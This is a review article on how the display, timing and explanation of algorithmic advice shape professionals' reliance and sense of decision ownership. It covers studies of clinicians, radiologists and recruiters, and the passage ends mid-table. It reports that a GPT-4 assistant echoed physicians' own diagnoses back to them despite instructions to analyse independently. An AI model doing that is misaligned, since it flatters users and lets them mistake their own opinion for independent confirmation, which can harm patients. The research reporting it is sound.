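# How the presentation, timing and explanation of algorithmic advice affect professionals' ownership of decisions

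## What decision ownership means and how it is measured

Algorithmic advice is any output of a statistical or AI system given to the person who makes the final decision. Doctors receive it as risk scores and marked-up scans, recruiters as rankings of applicants, and staff in the criminal justice system as estimates of reoffending. Decision ownership is the professional's sense that they made the decision, that the reasons for it are their own and that they answer for it. Researchers study ownership alongside behaviour, chiefly how closely people follow the advice and how readily they depart from it. The design of the advice can affect each of these differently. Most of the evidence concerns behaviour. Far fewer studies measure ownership, and those that do use differently worded questions.

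### From a score to a decision

Suppose a hospital physician has to decide whether to move a man with pneumonia to intensive care. A model uses his vital signs and blood results to estimate a 60% probability that he will need intensive care within 24 hours. The development team has already chosen which outcome the model predicts. If it had chosen death within 30 days, the same patient would have had a different probability.

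The hospital then sets a cut-off. This patient counts as high risk at a cut-off of 0.50 but not at 0.70. A lower cut-off catches more of the patients who will get worse but also causes more false alarms. In some fields the cut-off comes from a later step in the work. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Pathologists making this estimate have to consider a 25% threshold, because direct DNA sequencing requires it. Estimates of 24% and 26% are nearly the same reading of the slide but fall on opposite sides of that threshold.

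The label can describe the patient ("High risk"), propose an action ("Intensive care review recommended"), or seem to leave the physician only a decision to confirm ("Triage decision: intensive care").

Designers have the most choice in how the advice is displayed. The physician may see the number, a coloured band, or both. The display may also include a confidence score (the system's stated probability that its output is correct) or an explanation, which can be reasons, highlighted features, similar cases or text meant to show why the system gave this output. The advice may be on the screen when she opens the record or appear only after she has entered her own view. It may sit in a corner, block her order until she responds, or stay hidden unless her view differs from the model's output. *SimClinician* (2025) describes a simulated workplace for psychologists who diagnose with AI support.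 It shows the risk on a gauge with colour bands, next to a suggested step such as scheduling a confirmatory interview. Psychologists can confirm the suggestion with one click, but overriding it requires a short attestation. This extra step is meant to reduce impulsive changes, but it also makes disagreeing slightly more work than agreeing.

Finally, the physician moves the patient or keeps him on the ward. Design affects even this step, because someone chose which buttons she has, whether she can record a reason, and whether anyone will later review her overrides.

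### Ownership, responsibility and agency

If this physician clicks "confirm" under thirty red bands in one shift and a colleague asks whether she is responsible for those patients, she will say yes and mean it, because she signed the orders. But she may have no reason beyond the score for sending the man with pneumonia to intensive care. She feels fully responsible, though she hardly made the decision. This *felt responsibility* is the part of ownership that studies most often measure, by asking people how much they agree with statements such as "I feel responsible for the outcome". Ownership is also incomplete when a physician has worked through the case and has her own reasons, but her hospital forbids any departure from the score, so she has no control over the decision.

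*Sense of agency* is the experience of controlling one's actions and their effects. A person who clicks "confirm" and sees the bed request go through can have a strong sense of agency even if someone or something else made the choice. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, distinguishes the immediate, unreflective feeling of being the agent from the explicit judgement that one was. Decision ownership is closer to the judgement, but it also includes having reasons for the decision and being answerable for them.

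For simple tasks one can calculate how much of a decision the person made. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, start from the uncertainty (entropy, written H) in a person's choices and work out what fraction remains once the system's output is known:

human share = H(choice, given the output) / H(choice)

The human share of a decision is 0% when the algorithm's output settles the choice and 100% when the choice is independent of that output. In a laboratory study, 60 participants sorted items into intact and faulty with the help of a weaker and a stronger classifier. If the less able sorters had used the stronger classifier ideally, their share would have been 12%. Their actual share was 46%, and they would have done better to follow the classifier every time, so a person can have a large share in a decision and make it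 worse.

The same group also rated their own contribution on a seven-point scale. With the stronger classifier they put it at 2.5, but they gave 4.3 to the statement that a human with this system "remains responsible for the classification process". The questions differ, so the size of the gap is not reliable, and both ratings fell as the classifier improved. Still, the ratings fit the pattern of the physician with her thirty clicks, who had a small part in the choice but a good deal more responsibility for it.

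*Attributed responsibility* is what other people, such as jurors or patients, assign to the professional. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient who was harmed after chemotherapy, and asked lay people and German physicians whether other careful doctors could have made the same treatment decision. When the doctor chose a nonstandard dose, American lay people gave the decision 5.16 out of 7 if the AI had recommended that dose and 4.74 if the doctor had gone against the AI. German physicians also made this distinction, but German lay people did not. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) similarly reported that doctors who go against AI advice could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. These judgments do not depend on what the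 doctor felt, so she may fully own her decision to disagree with the AI and be judged more harshly for it.

Observers' judgements of who owns a decision also depend on how much of the work the AI did. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults without legal expertise read about a legal decision that turned out badly. Participants rated how far the decision was the human reviewer's own and how responsible the reviewer was. When the AI had only searched and organised documents, the ratings were 5.66 and 5.56 out of 7. When it had done most of the analysis, they were 3.88 and 3.87. Liu and Li point out that the ratings partly reflect careful reading, because the second version spelled out how little the reviewer did.

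*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found that people took more responsibility for a bad outcome when their teammate was an AI than when it was a person. Its 302 participants imagined belonging to a two-member team in a bank whose loan processing had proved discriminatory, with no indication of who had caused it. They assigned themselves 47.8 points of responsibility out of 100 if the teammate was an AI and 40.8 if it was a person. In three further studies, some of which asked about another employee instead of oneself, the gap was 9 to 14 points. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute it to the belief that an AI lacks the autonomy to be blamed. The scenarios were all imagined, and the effect in the first study was small. The finding is compatible with people feeling less responsible as an AI does more of the work, because their share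 can shrink and still be larger than it would be beside a colleague who can take some of the blame. Felt responsibility therefore depends partly on who else could be blamed for an error, so it is a poor measure of whether the person made the decision.

### Rating scales and their limits

Nearly all measurement of ownership comes from questionnaires. The most detailed one for clinicians belongs to Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, who wrote 22 items because they knew of no validated instrument for the sense of agency in clinical decisions. Respondents answer on a four-point scale, and the items fall into three groups:

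- Ownership: "I regard the decisions I reached through the system as entirely my own."
- Responsibility: "I consider it my responsibility to critically evaluate the system's recommendations before deciding."
- Influence: "The system restricted my ability to decide as I wanted."

Other researchers group these concepts differently. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of people preparing for a negotiation, measures ownership with three items: whether the preparation felt like the participant's own work, whether they felt responsible for its content, and whether it reflected their own reasoning. Felt responsibility is therefore part of the ownership score here, but a separate scale in the clinicians' questionnaire. Studies also classify control differently. Fregosi and colleagues count feeling "fully in control" as ownership, whereas the negotiation study puts control under decision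 agency. Respondents may not separate ownership and control sharply either, since the two ratings correlated at 0.81 in Liu and Li's data. Two studies that report an effect on "ownership" may have measured rather different things, so it helps to read the items before interpreting the results.

Respondents also cannot know the answers to some items. On one item in the clinicians' scale, they judge whether they would have reached essentially the same decisions without the system, but a physician who saw the 60% figure before forming a view has no way to check this.

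The more serious difficulty is that professionals know which answer the job requires. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports the argument of two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that accepting risk and owning outcomes must remain doctors' responsibilities however accurate AI becomes. Most participants in the British interviews and focus groups of *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making* agreed that clinicians should ultimately bear responsibility for patient outcomes. "I'm the one signing the treatment orders," one doctor said, before wondering how much blame for wrong advice belonged to the developers. Professional bodies are still working out that division, and Muoio (2026), in *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, described a new American Medical Association framework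 on the subject. A doctor who agrees that she feels responsible may therefore be stating a duty rather than reporting a feeling. And if nearly everyone in a study agrees strongly, the answers leave little room to detect the effect of a change in the display, even if it altered how people reached their decisions.

Telling physicians that they are fully responsible does not obviously improve their diagnoses. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, told one group of physicians that they bore full responsibility for AI-assisted diagnoses. That group got 59.6% of diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in a control group, with 24 physicians in each. Physicians who saw prompts about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI got 71.7% right. Liu and Wu did not measure felt responsibility, so it is unclear whether the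 full-responsibility statement left that feeling unchanged or changed it without affecting the diagnoses. Quite possibly the physicians already assumed they were fully responsible.

Self-reports about behaviour have the same weakness. Of the 65 radiologists surveyed in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only four agreed that they tend to look less thoroughly at a scan after a negative AI result. The paper presents that figure only as a perception. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, measured performance in an experiment. When the AI had wrongly suggested that a mammogram was clear, radiologists who read without it had 32% higher sensitivity (the share of cancers found) than those who used it. The two studies involved different radiologists, scans and tools, and the experiment's test set was deliberately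 stocked with AI errors, but four out of 65 still looks low.

Questionnaires do detect some effects if they include the right questions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) had 240 lay participants rank three stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. When the AI tied its arguments to the participant's own circumstances, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. Participants' ratings of the AI's correctness and trustworthiness did not detectably change, but they reported feeling more influenced. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), a study of people reporting illegal content online, includes a similarly useful item, "I felt like I was just following the AI suggestions". Admitting to that is easier than denying responsibility. Researchers can also measure how strongly each respondent tends to give socially approved answers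 and adjust for it. Nyilasy and colleagues did this in their first study and still found their effect.

Researchers can also measure agency indirectly, by asking people to estimate time. A person presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the interval. People tend to judge the interval shorter when their own voluntary act causes the tone, an effect psychologists call intentional binding. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* gives one reason to use such a measure: explicit reports of agency may be biased towards what respondents think the researcher expects. In *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, interval estimates grew gradually longer as the level of automation rose, and they correlated with explicit ratings of agency. The method suits actions with near-instant effects, but the consequences of an intensive care transfer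 take hours to appear. A time estimate also doesn't show whose reasons led to the transfer.

### Weight of advice

Reliance is how far the final decision follows the advice, whether or not the advice is right. When the judgment is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

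If the physician first puts her patient's risk at 20%, sees the model's estimate of 60% and settles on 40%, she has moved 20 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she did not move, and a weight of 1 means she adopted the model's estimate. If she had reacted against the model and lowered her estimate to 10%, the weight would be −0.25.

The ratio is unreliable when the first estimate is close to the advice. Someone who starts at 58%, sees 60% and ends at 61% gets a weight of 1.5 for a change of three points, and someone who starts at exactly 60% gets no value. Many researchers clip the results to the range from 0 to 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that this can hide part of the effect. They instead use a measure from earlier work by Lee and colleagues, which divides the size of the person's movement by the sum of that movement and the remaining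 distance to the advice. This measure is always between 0 and 1, but it doesn't distinguish movement toward the advice from movement away from it. The physician who went down to 10%, away from the model's advice, would score 0.17, as though she had slightly followed it.

In experiments, people typically give human and other outside advice a mean weight of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. Clinicians can give algorithms more weight. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, showed general practitioners hypothetical patients and then the score of a real cancer risk calculator, and the doctors weighed the score about equally with their own judgement. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians gave a weight of 0.44 to an algorithm and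 0.31 to another clinician. These averages don't show how individual clinicians used the advice, which matters a great deal for ownership. An average of 0.5 may mean that every physician moves halfway toward the model's estimate, or that half of them ignore the model and the rest copy it.

The formula needs a first estimate, which researchers get from a judgment-first workflow, where the professional records a provisional judgment before the advice appears. In an advice-first workflow, the professional sees the advice before forming a judgment, as did some participants in the hiring experiment by Langer, König and Busch, who saw a ranking before they had studied the applicants. Researchers then use the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice. If physicians would have matched the model in 80% of cases anyway, an agreement rate of 85% is weak evidence of influence,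 so researchers need an unaided group for comparison. Rosbach and colleagues instead had the same pathologists judge the same images alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate in view. This method adds some noise, since an expert may read the same slide differently after two weeks even without advice.

### Right and wrong switches

High reliance is good when the advice is right, so judging a design requires knowing, for each case, whether the person's first answer was right and whether the advice was. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, an experiment on whether explanations can backfire, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues use "positive consultation" for cases where advice corrects a wrong first answer, and "negative consultation" for cases where the person abandons a right answer for wrong advice. Plainer names for these are "right switch" and "wrong switch". The table adds the two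 cases in which the person keeps their first answer when the advice differs.

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Right switch |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missed correction |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Justified disagreement |

If a display leads to ten more right switches and ten more wrong ones, it increases reliance without changing accuracy. Wrong switches are a form of overreliance, which means following wrong advice. Overreliance can still occur in an advice-first workflow, but switches can't be observed because professionals don't record a decision before seeing the advice.

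Rosbach and colleagues counted a wrong switch when a pathologist's unaided estimate fell on the correct side of the 25% threshold but both the AI's estimate and the pathologist's aided estimate fell on the wrong side. This happened in about 7% of aided assessments, and they cite rates of 6% to 11% from other medical fields. These rates understate how readily experts follow wrong advice, because the denominator includes cases in which the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong. If a wrong switch was possible in only one assessment in five, 7% overall would mean that pathologists switched in about a third of those assessments.

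*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept automated output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Wrong switches are its easiest symptom to count. *Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it would help. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, describe it as a drop in reliance after people have seen the algorithm make errors. People can also rely too little on an algorithm without disliking it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight on average, and attributed this to mistakes in how they combined the predictions with their own information. Radiologists in the mammogram experiment also missed cancers after false reassurance, so the same profession can rely on AI too little in one setting and too much in another.

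The pathologists who were more confident in their aided estimates relied on the AI more, while those who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on it less. Confidence is not the same as ownership, but this result is a reason to doubt that people who adopt a machine's answer, even a wrong one, will notice that it is less their own.

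## How the order of advice and judgment changes decisions

Hospitals can usually switch between advice-first and judgment-first workflows without changing the model. In a judgment-first workflow, professionals answer before they see the AI's advice. This seems to lower their agreement with the AI, including when its advice is correct, and experiments with doctors and radiologists have not found that it makes their final decisions more accurate. Researchers often recommend judgment-first workflows as a safeguard against overreliance, which suggests stronger evidence than studies of professionals provide.

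### What happens in each workflow

In an advice-first workflow, the physician treating the man with pneumonia sees the 60% risk before she reads his notes and blood results and decides. One risk is *anchoring*, the pull of an early value or answer on the judgment that follows. She may start from 60% and adjust only a little, when she would have settled on 20% without the score. She may also search for evidence more narrowly. If she expects the patient to get worse, she may notice his fast breathing and spend less time on the blood results that have improved since the morning. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen with a photograph of a mole, where a reader may look again at an ambiguous outline and see it as irregular after an explanation has mentioned an irregular border.

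In a judgment-first workflow, she reads the record without the score and enters a provisional decision, say a 20% risk and a bed on the ward. She then sees the 60% score and can keep her answer or change it. The score can't have influenced her first reading, and she can see how far apart the two estimates are. But she has also committed to a decision, and Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, point to several reasons why people find it hard to reverse one. People don't want to waste effort they have already made (the sunk cost effect), they favour evidence that they were right (confirmation bias), and they feel uncomfortable when a new belief conflicts with what they have just done (cognitive dissonance). Reopening a finished case also takes effort, much like returning to a task after an interruption. One study the paper cites, by Kirkebøen and colleagues, linked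 reversing a decision to more regret, even though the reversals improved results.

Judgment-first designs are a form of *cognitive forcing*, which pushes people to think about a case before they can rely on the AI. Other forms show the advice only on request or make users wait for a deliberately slow system. The study usually cited is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues with lay participants. Fogliato and colleagues report that participants in that experiment who answered first relied less on wrong advice, and that cognitive forcing has generally improved performance but slowed decisions.

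People who answer before seeing an AI's advice may agree with it less often because they avoid anchoring on it and think more independently, or because they are committed to the answer they have already given. Anchoring and commitment are hard to tell apart in an experiment because both predict less agreement among people who answer first than among people who see the advice first. If answering first improves judgment, people should make fewer mistakes when the AI is wrong and no more when it is right. If it only makes them stick to their first answer, they should also reject some correct advice that would have fixed their mistakes.

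### Agreement with right and wrong advice

Fogliato and colleagues tested both workflows on 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each radiologist read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked 33 possible findings on each one as present or absent. The AI gave a confidence score for every finding and put a red triangle beside any that scored 60% or more. Eleven radiologists saw the scores and triangles from the start. The other eight completed their own reading, clicked a button to reveal the AI's output, and could then revise their answers.

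Radiologists' final answers matched the AI's on 91% of findings in the advice-first group and 89% in the judgment-first group. The gap is small partly because most findings are absent in any given dog, and radiologists mostly agree with the AI about absent findings. When the AI flagged a finding, the advice-first group marked it as present 71% of the time, compared with 65% for the judgment-first group.

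The cut-off also made it possible to separate the triangle's effect from that of the X-ray itself, because findings that score 59% and 61% should look about equally suspicious, but only the one at 61% gets a triangle. At the cut-off, the chance that a radiologist would mark a finding as present jumped by 24 percentage points in the advice-first group and by 11 in the judgment-first group. The judgment-first radiologists had answered before they saw any triangles and rarely changed their minds, so most of their jump must have some other cause, such as an imperfect statistical fit near the cut-off. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore probably a better estimate of the triangle's effect than 24 points.

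Seeing the advice first influenced radiologists less when more was at stake. For flagged findings that did not need urgent care, the advice-first group marked 76% as present and the judgment-first group 65%. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists worked harder on critical findings and paid less attention to the advice. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing their main results, so it needs to be tested in a new study.

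The comparison of right and wrong advice used findings on which radiologists rarely disagree. The experiment counted the majority view of 10 to 13 other radiologists as the right answer, a standard that is most reliable for such findings. When the AI was right, the advice-first group got 96% of the findings right and the judgment-first group 94%. When the AI was wrong, the advice-first group got 62% right and the judgment-first group 66%. Radiologists who answered first seem to have adopted fewer of the AI's errors but also fewer of its corrections. With so few participants, and standard errors of one to four points, either difference could be due to chance.

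### Four kinds of AI support in two orders

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on skin disease. It appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI. The researchers combined the two orders with four kinds of AI support, making eight groups. One kind gave only the AI's diagnosis and a confidence score. The other three added an explanation: a heat map of the image areas that mattered most, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short text written by a language model. The researchers gave the language model the diagnosis from a separate image classifier, right or wrong, and asked it to list reasons for that diagnosis.

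In the first part, 623 lay people judged whether moles were melanoma or harmless. In the second, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students named up to three possible diagnoses for photographs of a wide range of skin conditions. Each person judged 12 images twice. The judgment-first groups answered alone, then again with the AI's support. The advice-first groups first answered with the support, then reconsidered after the researchers hid it. The AI was right on 10 of the 12 images for lay people and on about 9.5 of 12 for physicians.

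AI support raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the improvement was in recognising harmless moles, and hardly any was in recognising melanoma. The table shows the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, from answering alone to answering with each kind of support.

| Kind of support | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence score | +8.6 | −14.6 |
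| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language-model text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The published article shows the same pattern, and Columbia DBMI gives the figures for language-model text as about 13% and 21%. Whether the AI was right had a larger effect on lay people's accuracy when they read this text than when they saw only a diagnosis and a confidence score, a statistically significant difference. In one example, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and the text described the mole's two halves as not matching. Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, so a reader without medical training had little reason to doubt the diagnosis.

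Although the text is riskier when the AI is wrong, lay people gained more overall from it (7.7 points) than from the diagnosis and score alone (4.8 points), because the AI was usually right. The difference was not statistically significant. The figures in the table imply that, if people relied just as much on a less accurate AI, the text would still be better as long as the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

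The physicians' results were quite different. Without help, their first-listed diagnosis was right in only 11.5% of cases, and AI support raised this by 21.5 percentage points. They gained most from the diagnosis and score alone (25.8 points) and least from the language-model text (17.7 points). Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation, but a difference of this size could easily be chance in a sample this small. The text did help physicians' confidence match their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with the text, compared with 0.08 when they worked alone.

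When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy changed by about two points or less, whichever kind of support they had. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence that expertise protects against wrong advice. It may, but these physicians' accuracy was already so low that it could hardly fall. A physician who would have been wrong anyway can adopt the AI's wrong diagnosis and get the same score. The lay participants started near 70%, so their accuracy could fall much further.

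The medical students are a fairer comparison, because they did the same hard task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they were right only on images that the AI also got right. The share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among the students. This measure partly reflects skill, though, since students who ignored the AI would still count as deferential if they couldn't diagnose the images the AI got wrong.

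### Whether the order made people more deferential

Lay people deferred more often when they saw the advice first, by 7 to 10 percentage points for each of the four kinds of support. None of these differences was statistically significant on its own, but all four were in the same direction and came from different groups of people, so together they are decent evidence that order affected lay people.

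The evidence for physicians is much weaker. According to the article's abstract, seeing the AI's suggestions first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the AI was wrong. Columbia DBMI quotes Xu as saying that language-model explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference" among physicians. Among physicians given that kind of support, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. After Xu and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants, the gap was 12 points and not statistically significant. The 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so four physicians could account for most of the unadjusted gap.

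It is also unclear whether language-model text makes the order matter more. Among physicians, the estimated effect of order was largest with the text and almost zero with the diagnosis and score alone, but among lay people it was smallest with the text. The interaction between order and explanation was not significant in either group. A fluent explanation may plausibly have more influence on someone who has not yet formed a view, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

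The advice-first groups also gave their final answers after the AI's output had disappeared. In most workplaces the output would still be on the screen, and it might influence decisions more.

### Final accuracy

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders with 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to collaborate on diagnosis. In the advice-first group, 27 physicians gave the case to the AI and read its analysis before answering. In the judgment-first group, 43 physicians answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. The AI returned its own analysis and a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses,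 with comments on each. The physicians then had to keep or revise their answers.

Two other physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. The advice-first group averaged 85%, while the judgment-first group averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% after. The AI alone averaged 87%. The trial could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more between the two orders, so it can't rule out a smaller one.

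This table compares final performance across the experiments. Positive numbers favour judgment-first.

| Experiment | Participants | Judgment-first minus advice-first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 19 veterinary radiologists | about −1 point | not given |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 physicians | −3.0 points | −7.6 to 1.7 |
| Xu and colleagues | 153 physicians | −2.0 points | −9.1 to 5.0 |
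| Xu and colleagues | 623 lay people | +0.5 points | −1.7 to 2.6 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, though for professionals they all slightly favour showing the advice first. Earlier experiments with lay people also had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues cite one by Green and Chen in which answering before seeing the advice slightly improved performance, and one of their own in which order affected neither anchoring nor performance.

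Similar final accuracy does not mean that the order has no effect. In the veterinary experiment, advice-first added about 2 points of accuracy when the AI was right and cost about 4 points when it was wrong. If *a* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, then:

advantage of advice-first = 2a − 4(1 − a)

Advice-first is more accurate than judgment-first when the AI is right in more than two thirds of cases. The AI in that experiment was right on 94% of all findings, which would give advice-first an advantage of about 1.6 points. If the AI were right half the time, judgment-first would have an advantage of one point. The inputs are too uncertain to rely on the exact threshold, but the calculation shows how the order can change people's response to advice while leaving their average accuracy about the same. The calculation also treats all errors as equally serious, whereas a hospital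 might accept slightly lower overall accuracy if answering first helped its staff catch the AI's most dangerous mistakes.

### Better judgment or a stickier first answer

The veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers, equal to 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. Nearly all of the revisions moved towards the AI's answer.

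Their accuracy does not seem to justify their refusal to revise. These radiologists were right on 90% of findings and the AI on 94%, and their final answers differed on 11%. A finding is either present or absent, so one side was right in each remaining disagreement, and the AI must have been right in about two thirds of them, at least as judged by the majority view of the other radiologists. Many of the answers the radiologists kept were therefore errors that following the AI would have corrected. This fits the less flattering explanation, that answering first made them stick to what they had said.

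But professionals can still change their minds after committing to an answer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians revised their answers after seeing the AI's analysis, mostly for the better. The researchers looked separately at the final diagnosis and proposed next steps, the parts a doctor would act on. Scores on these parts rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The general practitioners studied by Pálfi and colleagues also moved a long way towards the cancer risk calculator's score after making their own estimates.

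The tasks may explain some of the difference. The radiologists had 33 findings to recheck on every X-ray, and the AI gave them a score but no reasons. The physicians received comments on their own diagnoses and had to say whether they would revise those diagnoses. They could also improve an answer by adding a next step, which is easier than admitting that a diagnosis was wrong. A radiologist has to reverse a yes or a no, whereas a general practitioner can move an estimate partway towards a score.

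Despite these revisions, the judgment-first physicians scored 8.9 points lower than the advice-first group on final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that matter most for the patient. The difference was statistically significant. Reluctance to revise could explain it, but so could a fault in the advice. Everett and colleagues noticed that the AI tended to repeat the physician's answers when given them first, even though they had instructed it to disregard those answers while forming its own analysis. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's list in 48% of judgment-first cases, compared with 3% of advice-first cases.

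When physicians judge a case before getting a chatbot's advice, the chatbot should therefore analyse it before receiving their answer. Otherwise, it may repeat a physician's opinion back to her, and she may mistake that for independent support. The veterinary radiologists did not have this problem because their AI worked only from the X-ray.

On the evidence so far, answering before seeing advice mainly makes people less responsive to it. Nobody has shown that it makes professionals better at telling right advice from wrong. The experiment by Xu and colleagues fits this reading, since lay people who answered first deferred less to the advice but were about as accurate overall. The trial by Everett and colleagues can't settle the question because its scores combine cases where the AI's suggestions were good with cases where they were poor.

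Answering before seeing advice may also protect people less once they have learned to trust the AI. The AEA RCT Registry's *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment* (2026) describes a trial with managers, run from the University of Stavanger. In the last case, every manager decides whether to continue a failing $100 million project, then receives misleading advice to finish it and can revise the decision. Half of the managers have already received helpful AI advice on two other cases. The trial will test whether that experience makes people more willing to follow the misleading advice. It won't compare answering before advice with answering after it, since both groups answer the last case before seeing advice. Data collection has finished with 102 eligible managers, about half the planned number. The registry entry, last updated on 6 November 2026, lists no results.

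### Time, usefulness and second opinions

It is unclear whether asking professionals to answer first slows them down. The veterinary radiologists spent an average of about 190 seconds on each X-ray in both groups. Fogliato and colleagues had expected judgment-first to take longer, and suggest that the advice-first radiologists may have considered the AI's output more carefully. But reading times varied so much that the study could have missed a moderate difference. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, judgment-first took an average of 688 seconds per case and advice-first 631, a difference that was not significant. It grew to 92 seconds and became significant when the analysis excluded six physicians, all in the judgment-first group, who had not fully followed the instructions. An extra minute and a half matters little for a difficult diagnosis, but it would add up over a day of routine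 cases.

The radiologists who answered first also found the AI less useful. Those who saw its output from the start reported larger gains in speed and confidence. This makes sense because advice that arrives after the work is done can't save much work. The physicians liked the system in either order, and at least 95% of each group said they would use it in their daily work. Neither experiment included a question about whether the decisions felt like the participants' own, and a tool can be useful or pleasant without affecting that.

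Order may also influence what professionals do about a disagreement. For each finding, Fogliato and colleagues asked the radiologists whether they would want a colleague's opinion before making the final call. Both groups said yes for only about 1% of findings. But when they disagreed with the AI, the advice-first radiologists, who saw its advice while still making up their minds, were more likely to want a colleague's view. So answering first made radiologists readier to disagree with the AI but less inclined to have the disagreement checked. A clinic that adopts judgment-first could compensate by automatically sending these disagreements to a second reader.

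## How the order of advice and judgment changes responsibility

The order of advice and judgment could affect how responsible a professional feels for a decision and how responsible other people think she is. There is better evidence for the effect on other people's judgments. Mock jurors and members of the public judged doctors more favourably when the doctors had formed a view before consulting the AI. In an experiment that measured felt responsibility directly, the order made no reliable difference, but it was a small experiment and most of its participants were students. None of these studies measured both kinds of responsibility for the same decision.

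### What work-design theory predicts

Work-design theory explains how the features of a job affect people's motivation and satisfaction. Hackman and Oldham's influential 1976 version links people's sense of responsibility to their autonomy, meaning their freedom to decide how to do the work. It also includes *task identity*, the extent to which someone does a whole piece of work rather than part of one, and *feedback from the job*, what people learn from the work itself about how well they are doing.

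Langer, König and Busch (2020), in *Changing the means of managerial work*, applied the theory to recruiters who receive an automated ranking of applicants. They predicted that people would feel less responsible if they saw the ranking before making their own judgment. A recruiter who sees the ranking first already knows whom the system favours, so she may feel less free to choose. The system has also done some of the comparing, so she may not feel that she has done the whole task. If she agrees with the ranking, she may feel that the system made the decision before she started, even if she studied every application. If she judges the applicants first, she does the whole task herself, and the ranking then gives her some feedback on her choice.

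In a 2007 meta-analysis by Humphrey and colleagues, psychological states such as felt responsibility correlated at 0.27 to 0.51 with autonomy and at 0.20 to 0.27 with task identity. These correlations don't show that autonomy causes felt responsibility, since people who feel responsible for their work may also be more inclined to describe it as autonomous. They also concern whole jobs, whereas the order of advice is one detail of a task.

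A judgment-first workflow, in which professionals must answer before they see the advice, may not give them more autonomy. It protects their freedom to reach their own conclusion but takes away some of their freedom to choose how they work. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* that clinicians may see such workflows as a threat to their autonomy.

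### A hiring experiment with three groups

Langer and colleagues tested their prediction on 122 people in Germany, 71% of them students, mostly of psychology or business. Participants imagined they were hiring managers at a telecommunications company and filled five sales manager posts. For each post, they could listen to six applicants introduce themselves in recordings about a minute long. The ranking put two applicants in each of three categories, from A (high job fit) to C (low job fit).

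Thirty-six participants saw the ranking before they opened the recordings. Another 44 chose an applicant first, then saw the ranking and could change their choice. The remaining 42 never saw a ranking. After the first, third and fifth tasks, participants rated three statements about responsibility from 1 to 7, including "I feel responsible for the outcome of this hiring decision".

| Group | Responsibility, task 1 | Task 3 | Task 5 | Satisfaction with decisions (average) |
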